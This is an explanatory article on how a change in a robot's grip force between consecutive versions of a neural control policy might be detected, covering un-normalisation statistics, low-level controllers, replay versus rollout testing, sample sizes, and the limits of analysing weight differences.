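# The limits of interpretability in finding what changed between two versions of a neural control policy

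## What sets a robot's grip force, and what is a new policy version?

A neural control policy is a neural network that turns a robot's camera images, joint readings and sometimes a written instruction into motor commands. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine which command it produces for each input. Each saved set of weights is a version of the policy, also called a checkpoint. Robot makers regularly train an existing version further, save the result and send it to the robots. The old version and the one trained from it are consecutive versions. A robot usually does its tasks better with the newer version, but its behavior may also change in ways nobody intended or noticed, such as gripping objects harder.

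Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained networks. How well it can find a change by comparing the insides of two consecutive versions depends on where the change is. Grip force is a difficult case because the network rarely outputs a force. Several steps convert its output into finger pressure, and engineers can alter most of them without changing the network's weights. Most published comparisons of versions are of language models, while knowledge of how a command becomes a force comes from papers on single robot policies and from the software that runs the robots.

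### The parts of a policy

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to output robot actions. The part that reads images and text is called the backbone, and the part that produces the commands is called the action head, or action expert in some papers. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, which the robot maker AgiBot runs on a fleet of two-armed robots. Its backbone combines a vision encoder with a language model of about two billion weights, and its action expert has about 300 million.

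The action expert outputs several future commands at once, called a chunk. In AgiBot's policy, a chunk holds 30 commands and the robot carries out 30 a second, so a gripper can keep closing for up to a second based on images taken before it touched anything. The action expert produces each chunk by flow matching, which starts from random noise and reshapes it into a series of commands over several steps.

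A rollout is one run of the policy on a robot or in simulation, in which the policy's actions determine what the cameras show next. In replay, someone feeds recorded observations to the policy and notes its commands without carrying them out. The difference matters most at load time, when a robot has taken up a new version but not yet moved under it, because replay is possible before the first rollout on that robot.

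### From the network's output to newtons

What leaves the action head is a number without a unit. Robots differ in their joints and grippers, so engineers normalise the recorded commands before training, which means that they rescale them to a common range. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists the usual schemes: scaling between two quantiles of the data, scaling to zero mean and unit variance, and scaling between the minimum and the maximum. When the policy runs, the software reverses the operation with statistics that it has stored from the dataset. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, gives the quantile version of this un-normalisation as

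command = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Here z is the network's output for one dimension of the action, and q01 and q99 are the values below which 1% and 99% of the dataset's commands lie. The command on the left is back in physical units.

For a gripper that command is usually an opening between the fingers. This holds even for some policies that use force-related signals. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *MIM-VLA*, built a policy that reads the current in the gripper's motor, and it still outputs positions. A low-level controller, a fast loop closer to the motor, then drives the fingers towards the target opening. If an object is in the way, the fingers stop at its surface short of the target, and the controller goes on pushing. In the simplest design it pushes in proportion to the distance that is still missing:

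force = stiffness × (object width − commanded opening)

Stiffness is the number of newtons that the controller adds for each missing millimetre.

A hypothetical gripper has a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm and holds a rigid object 60 mm wide. The old policy version commands an opening of 40 mm. The object stops the fingers 20 mm short of that, so they press with 10 N, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. The new version commands 28 mm, so the fingers stop 32 mm short and press with 16 N.

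In both cases they stand still at 60 mm. A camera image of the grasp looks the same, and so does the reading of the finger joints. Lee and Lim (2026), in *VisForce*, made deliberate use of this when they tested a robot hand at three levels of force: they chose a rigid object because it barely deforms, so that the scene stayed almost the same while the force changed. The joint readings are no better, since position alone, as Lee and colleagues point out, cannot separate a stable hold from continued squeezing. Motor current does rise with the load. It also depends on the motion and on the dynamics of the motor, which is why they decline to treat it as a calibrated force. (A soft object would give more away, because the fingers would sink into it.)

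The formula leaves out several factors, including the motor's limit on current or torque, at which the grip force levels off. If that limit were 12 N in the invented gripper, the 28 mm command would produce 12 N instead of 16 N. If it were 10 N, the new command would not change the force at all. Some controllers also keep increasing the motor's effort until the fingers reach the commanded opening. Against a rigid object, such a controller ends at the motor limit whatever the commanded opening, so the grip force depends little on the policy.

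Other designs place a force loop underneath the policy. *FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs a policy at 30 Hz above a touch-based servo at 500 Hz, and a corrector raises the grip force when the sensors detect the start of a slip. On a deformable shell, the peak force was 29 times lower than with a simpler controller that ramps up the force by reflex. This was one test on one kind of object, but it shows that the choice of controller can matter far more than the difference between 10 and 16 N.

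### Sixteen newtons from the old weights

A harder grip after an update therefore need not come from the weights. Suppose the gripper's stored range is 0 to 80 mm and the old network outputs 0.5. The un-normalised command is 0.5 × 80 = 40 mm. Each of the changes below raises the grip force from 10 N to 16 N.

| What changed | Network output | Stored range | Commanded opening | Stiffness | Force |
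|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old version) | 0.50 | 80 mm | 40 mm | 0.5 N/mm | 10 N |
| The weights | 0.35 | 80 mm | 28 mm | 0.5 N/mm | 16 N |
| The stored range | 0.50 | 56 mm | 28 mm | 0.5 N/mm | 16 N |
| The controller's stiffness | 0.50 | 80 mm | 40 mm | 0.8 N/mm | 16 N |

Analyzing the weights can reveal the cause of a change in grip force only if the weights changed. If only the stored range or the stiffness differs, the network is identical, and so are its internal computations for a given input. A higher stiffness could come from a new controller setting or a different gripper. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Gripper-aware Vision Language Action Models*, note that grippers differ in contact mechanics and in how they transmit force, but that existing VLAs are often designed as if the gripper made no difference.

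Software packages differ in where they keep the stored range. A copy on D-Robotics' server of older code from LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, keeps such statistics inside the policy, as parameters that training does not update. OpenTau, a toolkit for robot policies, has an option that removes them from the saved weights file. Someone comparing two weight files from the LeRobot code would therefore see a change from 80 to 56 mm as an altered number among parameters that should have stayed fixed. Files saved with OpenTau's option would not show the change.

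Tai tested the effect of using the wrong normalisation statistics while keeping everything else correct. He took recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, normalised their commands, and kept the recordings that still succeeded in the simulator when he decoded them with the correct statistics. He then decoded the same sequences with statistics from a sibling dataset, which someone could plausibly pick by mistake. Success fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 on one group of tasks, and from 26 of 26 to none on another. When he blended the two sets of statistics, 17 of 28 sequences succeeded a quarter of the way to the wrong statistics, 7 succeeded at half and none at three quarters.

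For grip force, this evidence is indirect. The sequences came from demonstrations rather than a network, and the robot was simulated. More importantly, none of Tai's substitutions changed the gripper's own dimension. Software often passes the gripper value through without rescaling it, and the failures came from the arm going to the wrong place. A change in range from 80 to 56 mm can therefore affect grip force only if the policy's software also rescales the gripper command. If it does, Tai's method gives the size of the change before the robot moves. The command shifts by the change in q01 plus z times the change in the range, here 0 + 0.5 × (56 − 80) = −12 mm, which adds 6 N at 0.5 N/mm. The calculation requires the two sets of statistics and a few typical values of z, but doesn't require running the network.

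Statistics and weights can also change together, which is probably more common. When engineers continue training on new data, they can keep the old statistics or compute new ones. *FAN* (2026), a paper on adapting VLAs step by step to new data, treats the statistics as the policy's coordinate system, so the same prediction means a different physical action when they change. If the gripper never opens wider than 56 mm in the new data, a version trained with that range would have to output about 0.71 to command the old 40 mm. Its raw output would differ from the old 0.5 while its grip stayed at 10 N. Comparing raw outputs can therefore hide a real change in the commands or suggest one that didn't happen, so anyone who wants to compare commands should convert them to millimetres first.

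Numerical precision also affects a policy's commands. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), a release announcement for that library, puts the memory needed to run one VLA at about 12 GB in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Li and colleagues store their backbone at 4 bits per weight. Coarser numbers produce slightly different commands from nominally the same version, though how different is hard to say in general. Just above 0.5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, which in the invented gripper amounts to 0.3 mm or 0.16 N. Rounding the last number alone therefore cannot produce an extra 6 N. Rounding at every layer could add up to more, but its effect on grip force would have to be measured.

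Policies that start from random noise have one more setting, the number of steps they take to turn the noise into a finished chunk. An operator can lower this number to save time, but the commands will change somewhat. The noise also differs from run to run, so the same version with the same settings can give different gripper commands for the same image unless someone fixes the noise.

Tai concludes that checks should cover the "executable policy", meaning the network together with its image processing, un-normalisation and controller conventions. This seems right for grip force, even if his simulated failures prove rare in practice. A matching fingerprint of the weights file establishes that the weights are the same, but not that the robot will grip with the same force.

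### Where ten newtons came from in the first place

Many policies have no specified grip force, so the old version's 10 N may not be a requirement that the new version violates. Li and colleagues describe a line of work in which the policy learns its grip strength from the reward for completing the task, and the force in the logs is "whatever the policy found sufficient".

In AgiBot's training, an episode earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise. Delivering an object intact earns the same reward whether the robot grips it at 10 N or 16 N, while dropping it earns nothing. As long as the objects are sturdy, training therefore pushes only towards grips that never slip. I would expect grips to become slowly firmer as a result, but this is only an expectation.

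 Wang and colleagues scored task success and cycle time, and neither number would reveal such a drift.

When a policy learns from demonstrations, its grip force comes from the operator, but there is still no force target. An operator who steers a gripper by remote control often closes it further than the object allows. The recording keeps the commanded position, and the network learns to reproduce it. The difference between the 40 mm command and the 60 mm object therefore reflects how firmly the operator squeezed the handle, and demonstrations from a second operator who squeezes harder could produce the 28 mm command.

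Other policies do take force as an input or a goal. Lee and Lim draw the current force of each finger as an arrow on the wrist camera's image, and the desired force as an arrow on a second image that shows the goal. For an egg, they set a target of 0.4 N per finger, between 0.12 N, at which it should slip, and 1.0 N, at which it should break. With these arrows the robot lifted the egg in 70% of trials, compared with 35% when the policy received the measured forces as plain numbers and the target as text in its instruction. On a rigid object, the measured force rose with the requested force when arrows were used, but differed only weakly between the three target levels when the target was given in other ways.

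Specifying a force is not enough to get it, and even this policy outputs only joint movements, leaving the hand to determine the resulting force. But the specified force gives a standard for testing both versions. One can request 0.4 N from the old version and the new one and measure what each delivers. If a policy has no force input, a grip of 16 N can't be judged right or wrong until someone decides how hard the robot should grip.

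In an intermediate design, the policy receives measured feedback but has no force target. Lee and colleagues had their robot probe two objects and pick the one that resisted more. It chose correctly in 75.0% of trials over 13 pairs of objects with the motor signals, and in 48.8%, about chance, with the same base policy without them. A policy that works from images and joint positions alone seems to have little information about how hard the object is pushing back.

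### How one version follows another

The simplest way to make a new version of a policy is to collect more demonstrations of the same kind and fine-tune, which means continuing to train from the existing weights. Hugging Face has made this a routine of deploying, correcting and fine-tuning again. An operator watches the policy run, takes over with a second arm when it goes wrong, records the correction and hands control back. The operator may be correcting a missed shelf or a tilted cup, but they also control the gripper while doing so, and those gripper commands enter the training data too.

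Reinforcement learning on deployed fleets is faster and needs fewer human actions. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's summary of its own work, describes a loop in which robots do real tasks, upload records of successes, failures and human interventions, and receive an updated policy. A second network, the critic, estimates how likely a chunk of commands is to lead to success, and training shifts the policy towards chunks with high estimates.

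Wang and colleagues ran this in two stages, starting from a policy fine-tuned on 336.6 hours of demonstrations. In the offline stage, they updated the whole policy, both the backbone and the action expert, on 652.5 hours of stored data, about a third of it from failures. In the online stage, they froze the backbone and trained only the action expert while 16 robots worked on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. Consecutive versions from the online stage therefore have identical backbones, so it would be easy to swap action experts between them, and any change caused by the weights must come from the action expert.

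The learner sent out new weights every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded them between episodes. In an eight-hour run, the median time from publication to arrival on a robot was 38 seconds, and 99% of deliveries took 55 seconds or less. These times depend on the network connection, but delays this short leave little time for the supplier to send an update notice, and even less for someone to compare the gripper's force with the previous version's.

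The gains are large for four hours of work, or about 60 robot-hours of data. The average score over the eight tasks was 0.76 for the policy trained on demonstrations, 0.88 after the offline stage and 0.95 after the online stage. AgiBot's paper reports the last figure as a 95% success rate, which is a little generous because only the four grocery tasks were scored by the share of successful episodes. For the four long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged them. On these tasks the score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and then to 0.91, and the average run became almost 24 seconds shorter. Faster handling puts larger forces on a held object, so the grip may well have become firmer as the robot got faster. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly model the safety of execution.

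A later, larger system takes its training targets from the robots' own actions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pool their runs, and people only reset the scene and label each run a success or a failure. The algorithm identifies what happened shortly before a failure, finds similar moments in successful runs, and trains the policy more often on the actions the successful robots took there. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. If firm grips happened to be overrepresented in the successful runs, the policy would learn to copy them, because the label records only whether the phone was properly packed.

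While training proceeds, robots in this fleet on the same task may run different policy versions, because they do not all update at the same time. Two identical grippers side by side could therefore hold identical objects with different forces, one with 10 N and the other with 16 N.

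## How is a change in grip force between versions established?

A firmer grip shows in the robot's behavior whatever its cause, so engineers can look for the change without examining the network's internals. They can replay recordings through both versions on a computer, or run both versions on a robot and measure the force. Replay is quick enough to cover thousands of grasps, but it yields only commands, from which engineers have to infer the force.

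### Replay step by step

Replay uses recordings of the old version at work, such as the camera images, joint readings and instructions from a few hundred grasps. An engineer loads both versions into the same software and gives them the same recorded observation and the same random seed, so that both start from the same noise. Each version outputs a chunk of commands. The engineer converts the gripper commands in each chunk to millimetres, using that version's own statistics, and subtracts the old from the new. For the invented gripper, an observation from the middle of a hold gives 28 − 40 = −12 mm. At 0.5 N/mm, the predicted increase in grip force is 6 N, provided the controller is the same and the motor stays below its limit.

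Repeating this for every recorded observation gives a difference for each moment of each grasp. Sorting the differences by object and by phase shows which objects and phases the change affects. For example, the two versions may differ only after the fingers touch the object, or they may differ on boxes but not on bottles. Replaying the old version should also roughly reproduce its recorded commands. If it doesn't, the test computer probably processes images or rounds numbers differently from the robot, and the comparison is unreliable.

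Researchers already use replay in this way, though not for grip force. *SR-Reward* (2025) compares two policies for a simulated door-opening task on observations from 50 recorded runs. It plots each action dimension separately and takes the close match as a sign that the policies behave alike. Separate plots matter for grip force because the gripper is often one dimension among many, and an overall average could hide a 12 mm shift.

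Some difference between versions is normal, so a measured difference needs a baseline. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated threading task and compared their commands on held-out observations, with matched noise. The commands became more alike early in training, then less alike as each policy increasingly fitted its own demonstrations. Further training can therefore change a policy's commands even when the task stays the same. One possible baseline is how much the old version's commands vary when the engineer changes the seed.

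### Why old recordings are not enough

Every observation in the replay arose while the old version was in control. Once the new version runs the robot, its own commands determine what the cameras and sensors register next. A theorem from reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes the consequence exact. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, state it for the return, which is an average of the rewards over a run in which each later step counts for less by a factor γ below 1. The reward can be any bounded quantity that depends on the state and the action. If the reward is the grip force, the return is an average grip force, and the lemma reads

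new return − old return = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a)

The advantage, A(s, a), is how much the return from state s onward rises if the robot carries out command a once and then follows the old version, compared with following the old version throughout. The average runs over the states that the robot visits under the new version and the commands that the new version gives there. Replay instead averages over the states visited under the old version.

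Kakade and Langford also worked out how much this mismatch can matter. Let Ā be the average advantage over the old version's states, and ε the largest advantage, positive or negative, that the new version's commands have in any state. When the new version replaces the old one completely, the guarantee is

new return − old return ≥ (Ā − 2γε) / (1 − γ)

Since Ā can't be larger than ε, the right-hand side is never positive once γ exceeds one half. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will grip harder, even if the new commands would raise the force on average over the recorded states. Kakade and Langford note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the change is as unfavorable as the bound allows. A robot is unlikely to be one of these cases, but the engineer can't tell from the recordings alone.

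*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a mirrored form of the lemma for runs of fixed length. This form averages over the old version's states, as in replay, but it requires the value of each command when the *new* version controls everything that follows. Finding that value normally means running the new version, so rollouts are still needed.

A small difference can grow in this way. Suppose the invented policy also reads the motor current, and both versions close the gripper by a further 1.6 mm for each newton above 10 N that the current indicates. At a reading of 10 N, the old version commands 40 mm and the grip stays at 10 N, while the new version commands 37.6 mm. Replay therefore shows a difference of 2.4 mm, which would correspond to a grip of 11.2 N.

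On the robot, the next reading is 11.2 N. The new version responds by closing a further 1.92 mm, and the force rises to about 12.2 N. The force reaches 14.0 N after five such rounds and levels off at 16 N. Predicting this from replay would require knowing how the new version responds to readings between 11 and 16 N, and the old version's recordings contain no readings in that range.

The same replay would have been accurate without the current signal. On a rigid object, the images and joint readings during the hold are the same at either force, so the new version keeps receiving the observations that the engineer replayed. For a policy that uses only images and joint readings, replay is therefore more reliable for predicting the grip on rigid objects than the movement of the arm. It is less reliable for soft objects and for any update that changes how the arm approaches the object.

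### What rollouts cost

In rollouts the new version produces its own states, which removes the mismatch. The price is repetition, because forces vary from one grasp to the next. Two conventional settings determine how many grasps a test needs. A significance level of 5% means that the test reports a change in 5% of cases where there is none. A power of 80% means that it detects a real change of the assumed size four times out of five. When the engineer measures force, the number of grasps per version is approximately

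n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

If the forces have a standard deviation of 6 N and the shift is also 6 N, this gives 16 grasps per version. Halving the shift to 3 N quadruples the number to 64. The measurement needs a force sensor, for example in a dummy object that the robot grips.

Scoring each rollout only as a success or a failure is far less informative. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85% takes 686 rollouts per version, according to the corresponding formula for yes-or-no outcomes. At two minutes per rollout, including the time to reset the scene, testing both versions would take about 46 hours. A fleet like AgiBot's would have moved on to later versions long before the test ended. If the firmer grip prevents a few drops, the success rate rises and the engineer sees an improvement.

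A change that appears only in some grasps is even harder to find. If it affects 1% of them, the chance that a sample of n grasps includes no affected grasp is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 grasps. But even then, if forces have a standard deviation of 6 N, a single grasp at 16 N instead of 10 N does not stand out. The average doesn't help much either, because a 6 N increase in 1% of grasps raises it by only 0.06 N.

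| Change to detect | What the engineer records | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean force up by 6 N | Force, standard deviation 6 N | 16 grasps |
| Mean force up by 3 N | Force, standard deviation 6 N | 63 grasps |
| Success down from 90% to 85% | Success or failure | 686 rollouts |
| 6 N more in 1% of grasps, met at least once | Anything | 299 grasps for a 95% chance |
| 6 N more in 1% of grasps, detected in the mean | Force, standard deviation 6 N | About 157,000 grasps |

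Combining the two methods makes sense for rare changes. A computer can replay a fleet's stored recordings and pick out the few grasps in which the commands differ most. The engineer can then recreate those grasps on a robot with a force sensor. This works only for changes that show up in the old version's recordings.

### How researchers compare robot policies

Most published comparisons of robot policies count successes over a small number of trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting. They also note that evaluators who see no clear result after the planned trials are often tempted to add a few more and test again. Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm, so the real error rate rises above the stated 5%.

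The STEP method lets an evaluator check the results repeatedly. Before the trials begin, the evaluator chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials. The software then calculates whether to stop or continue at every possible tally of successes, so that the chance of a false alarm across all the checks stays within the chosen error rate.

One of their experiments compared versions in the strict sense, since both were checkpoints from a single training run. A two-armed robot folded a towel, and the later checkpoint had trained for 70,000 more steps. Over 50 trials each, the earlier checkpoint succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. STEP and two older sequential tests needed between 17 and 23 trials per checkpoint to establish the improvement. The error of the predicted actions on recorded validation data had fallen by only about 16%, which gave little reason to expect a gain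 of 36 percentage points in success.

Smaller gaps were harder to establish. When two VLAs succeeded in putting a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, the tests were still inconclusive after 100 trials each. They were also inconclusive when one of the VLAs faced distracting objects more often and its success rate was 59% instead of 68%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size require a budget of about 500 trials. Consecutive versions often differ by less, so a typical evaluation with 50 trials would leave most differences between them unresolved.

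STEP handles only successes and failures. A later method, N-SCORE, accepts any measurement with a known minimum and maximum. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) applies it to measures such as partial progress on a task, and reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. Grip force would also qualify once divided by the gripper's maximum force.

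The procedure keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one per version, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ × (new measurement − old measurement)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using the earlier trials. If the new version's mean is no higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an evaluator who stops at 20 keeps to the 5% level. Suppose the invented gripper can exert at most 20 N. Then 10 N becomes 0.5 and 16 N becomes 0.8, and each pair of grasps multiplies the score by up to 1.3. Without any variation between grasps it would pass 20 after 12 pairs. Real grasps vary, and ξ takes time to adjust, so the actual number would be higher.

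Pairing the trials saves more grasps. If both versions grip the same objects in the same positions, subtracting the forces pair by pair cancels much of the variation between objects. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions' forces, the formula gives about 4 pairs instead of 16 grasps per version, though it somewhat underestimates the number needed when samples are this small.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, pair runs more closely than a real robot allows. They run each of 8,000 simulated cases twice with the same policy, starting state and seed, and with identical actions up to a chosen moment. At that moment they change the scene in one run, for instance by moving the target. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across fourteen policies.

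These pairs compare one policy under two conditions, but the same design would work for two versions. The simulator could repeat the old version's approach exactly until just before the fingers close, then give control to either version. Any difference in the grip would come from how each version grips rather than from its approach. How realistic the simulated force is depends on the simulator's contact model.

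The paired outcomes also show that changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average. The success rate of MolmoAct2, one of the VLAs, was 13.4 points lower in the changed scene. The policy solved 1,336 cases only in the unchanged scene and 264 only in the changed one. An update could likewise make some grips firmer and others looser while the mean stays at 10 N.

Sun and colleagues found a related problem with average success. They compared an earlier and a final checkpoint from the same training run that had similar success rates, and trained each further in the same way. The earlier checkpoint usually led to the better policy. In one test, they collected the same number of rollouts from each checkpoint, then trained a new policy on the original demonstrations plus that checkpoint's successful rollouts. On a mug-tidying task, the new policy succeeded 55.8% of the time with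 the earlier checkpoint's rollouts and 50.2% with the final one's.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to success having become more uneven across starting positions. A policy that succeeds half the time from every position has the same average as one that always succeeds from half of them and never from the rest. Given ten attempts per position, the even policy would almost always succeed at least once from any given position, while the uneven one would still fail from half of them and so have no successes to learn from there. In a chain of updates, two versions that look equal in a test can therefore lead to different successors. Sun and colleagues measured only success, so it is unknown whether grip force behaves the same way.

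### Showing where two versions disagree

An engineer can't tell from numbers over many grasps what the change looks like. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) developed a way to pick out short scenes in which two policies act differently. They tested it on agents that play the game Frogger or drive on a simulated highway.

One agent, the Leader, controls the simulation. At every step, the program also computes which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, the state is a disagreement state. The program then lets the Disagreer act on its own for 5 steps in Frogger or 10 on the highway, and records where it ends up. Then it resets the simulation to the disagreement state and continues with the Leader.

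The program ranks the disagreements by their consequences. Each agent has a learned estimate of how good a state is, and the program adds both agents' estimates for the state that each agent reached. The larger the difference between the two totals, the higher the disagreement ranks. The program then turns the top five scenes, chosen to limit overlap, into a video that shows both agents at once.

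The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which states the simulation reaches. Swapping helps address in practice the mismatch in the performance difference lemma. Ordinary replay corresponds to having only the old version lead. Having the new version lead as well adds the states it reaches to the comparison, but this requires a simulator or a robot.

Amitai and Amir tested the videos on people in two studies. In the first, 74 participants judged which of two Frogger agents played better. For all three pairs of agents, participants who saw disagreement videos were right significantly more often than those who saw separate highlights of each agent. In the second, 45 participants had to say how highway drivers differed, for example which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. The disagreement videos did better for only one of the two pairs, mostly because the separate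 highlights of one driver happened to be misleading. The method seems good at showing which agent is better but less reliable at showing how agents differ, which is what someone asking about a firmer grip wants to know.

The ranking has a more serious weakness for grip force. If one version delivers the object safely at 10 N and the other at 16 N, the final states are about equally good, so the disagreement ranks near the bottom of the list. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, class a disagreement as one of preference rather than ability if both agents are confident in their choice, rate the starting state about equally and rate their own outcomes about equally. Their example is a car that can merge either in front of another car or behind it. A firmer grip that never damages anything would often meet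 these conditions too. For the gripper, ranking disagreements by the difference in newtons would be simpler.

Both methods assume that an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as left or right. A gripper command is a continuous number, and two networks will almost never produce exactly the same one, so nearly every state would be a disagreement state under the original definition. The engineer has to set a threshold for disagreement, such as 2 mm, which corresponds to 1 N in the invented gripper. The threshold should exceed the variation that the old version shows between seeds.

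Even a large difference between the two versions' commands can be harmless when several commands are valid. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) notes that a policy that can represent several good actions may differ from another because the situation is ambiguous. Suppose both versions command 40 mm half the time and 28 mm the other half. With the same seed, one may still command 40 mm when the other commands 28 mm, because training can change which noise leads to which command. The engineer would record a 12 mm disagreement although the grip has not changed overall. The engineer can avoid this mistake by drawing many commands from each version for the same observation and comparing the two distributions.

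There is still little work on comparing policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works on it, against eight on finding an agent's critical states. The closest successor to Amitai and Amir's method is *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which covers consecutive versions of a policy. A user gives an agent feedback, the agent's policy changes, and the user judges whether it has improved. The study compared four ways of showing the old and new behavior side by side. Users judged most accurately when they saw demonstrations chosen for their contrast, which also countered their tendency to assume that their feedback had helped. Engineers may well have the same tendency when a new version scores higher on success.

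### From the change to its cause

With enough grasps and a force sensor, an engineer can establish that the new version grips boxes about 6 N harder and that the difference begins shortly after contact. This is enough to reject the version or lower the motor's limit. Comparing replay with rollouts narrows down the cause a little. If both versions give the same commands in millimetres in replay but the robot still grips harder in rollouts, the controller or the gripper has probably changed, unless the difference arises only in states that the recordings lack.

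If the commands differ, their size and timing don't explain why. The same 12 mm could come from an operator who squeezed harder during the corrections, or from a reward that favored grips that never slip. The cause matters when the robot handles a new object. A version that squeezes all rigid objects harder will also squeeze a glass jar harder, while one that has learned a firmer grip only for cardboard may not. If no test included a jar, both explanations fit the measurements equally well, and more grasps of the same boxes won't show which is right.

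## Why does the difference in weights not show the difference in grip?

The weights of the new version determine how it will command the gripper around a glass jar, even if nobody has tested it on one. An engineer who has both files can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight difference, which contains everything that training changed in the network. For a policy like AgiBot's, this is a list of more than two billion numbers, and nobody can read from it that the gripper now closes 12 mm further. The same difficulty appears in a network with four weights, so the length of the list is only part of the problem.

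### A network with four weights

Suppose a tiny network computes the grip force directly from one input x, which is 1 when an object is between the fingers:

force = a1 × ReLU(b1 × x) + a2 × ReLU(b2 × x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The network has two units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight b, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight a. With a1 = a2 = 1, b1 = 4 and b2 = 6, the force at x = 1 is 4 + 6 = 10 N.

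The table shows five edits. The length of a weight difference is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a common measure of how far apart two versions are.

| Edit | Length of the weight difference | Force at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (old version) | 0 | 10 N |
| b1 from 4 to 10 | 6 | 16 N |
| a1 from 1 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 16 N |
| a2 from 1 to 2 | 1 | 16 N |
| Swap the two units | 2.8 | 10 N |
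| Halve a1 and double b1 | 4.0 | 10 N |

The three edits that raise the force change different weights by different amounts, but each resulting network outputs 16x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so no test of their behavior could tell them apart. Swapping the units only reverses the order of a sum, and halving a1 while doubling b1 leaves their product the same. Researchers call such changes symmetries of the weights. The length of the difference doesn't show how much the force changes either, since a difference of length 1 adds 6 N, while a rescaling of length 4 adds nothing.

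An engineer can still find the answer here, because for positive x the formula reduces to (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2) × x, and the sum in brackets rises from 10 to 16. But this calculation uses all four weights, including those that stayed the same. Raising b1 by 6 adds 6 N only because a1 is 1. If a1 were 0, the same edit would not change the force, and if a1 were −1, it would lower the force by 6 N. In a policy with dozens of layers, the effect of one weight depends on a great many others and on the camera image, and no short formula gives the answer.

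Something similar happens in a real policy, at least in simulation. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, trained a VLA with seven billion weights to carry objects higher. They froze the policy and trained only 8 to 384 new numbers, each of which shifts many weights in a fixed pattern. With 256 numbers, the robot carried a bowl about 120 mm higher on one of the two training tasks and still succeeded in 92% of trials across both tasks.

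Some of these updates came from an evolutionary search, which tries random changes and moves towards the best ones. Its updates with 96 and 128 numbers both raised the bowl by about 107 mm, but across the different sizes, its weight differences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The low similarity may be partly because updates of different sizes can't move the weights in exactly the same ways. Updates from a gradient-based method were more alike, with a similarity of 0.41.

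Tcheng and Zhu also compared updates scaled to the same length. For the gradient-based method, the effect on carry height grew roughly with the square root of the number of trained values. Training 384 values instead of 32 would therefore make the effect about 3.6 times as large, even though the weight difference has the same length.

### How much of the difference affects the commands

For small changes, there is a simple approximation:

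change in action ≈ J(s) × weight difference

J(s) lists how sensitive each output is to each weight when the robot is in state s. In the small network at x = 1, the force rises by 4 N per unit of a1, by 6 N per unit of a2 and by 1 N per unit of b1 or b2. The predicted change in force is the sum of each sensitivity times the change in its weight. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) uses the same formula for policy networks, with an error that grows with the square of the length of the weight difference.

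For any positive x, the four sensitivities stay in the proportion 4 : 6 : 1 : 1, so only one of the four independent directions of weight change affects the force to first order. For example, raising b1 by 1 and lowering b2 by 1 leaves the force at 10 N.

Suppose a policy has 3 billion weights and is run on 10,000 recorded observations. For each observation, it outputs 350 numbers, such as 50 commands of seven numbers each. That makes 3.5 million outputs, so at most 3.5 million independent directions of weight change, about 0.1% of the 3 billion available, can affect any of them to first order. For the gripper alone, which accounts for one number in seven, the limit is 500,000.

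Training moves the weights along directions that affect the commands for the training data. The actual difference between two versions is therefore far from random, and it doesn't follow that 99.9% of it has no effect on the commands. But the training data may contain situations that the engineer's recordings lack. A direction with no effect on 10,000 grasps of boxes may still change the grip on a jar, so the engineer can't dismiss it as noise.

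One could also use the formula to look for the weights responsible. Multiplying each weight's change by its sensitivity gives that weight's share of the predicted 12 mm. This works while the changes are small. When a1 halves and b1 doubles, the formula predicts an increase of −0.5 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 2 N, although the force stays the same. The error arises because the sensitivity to b1 equals a1, which falls as b1 rises. Two versions of a policy may be thousands of training steps apart, so the approximation can fail in the same way.

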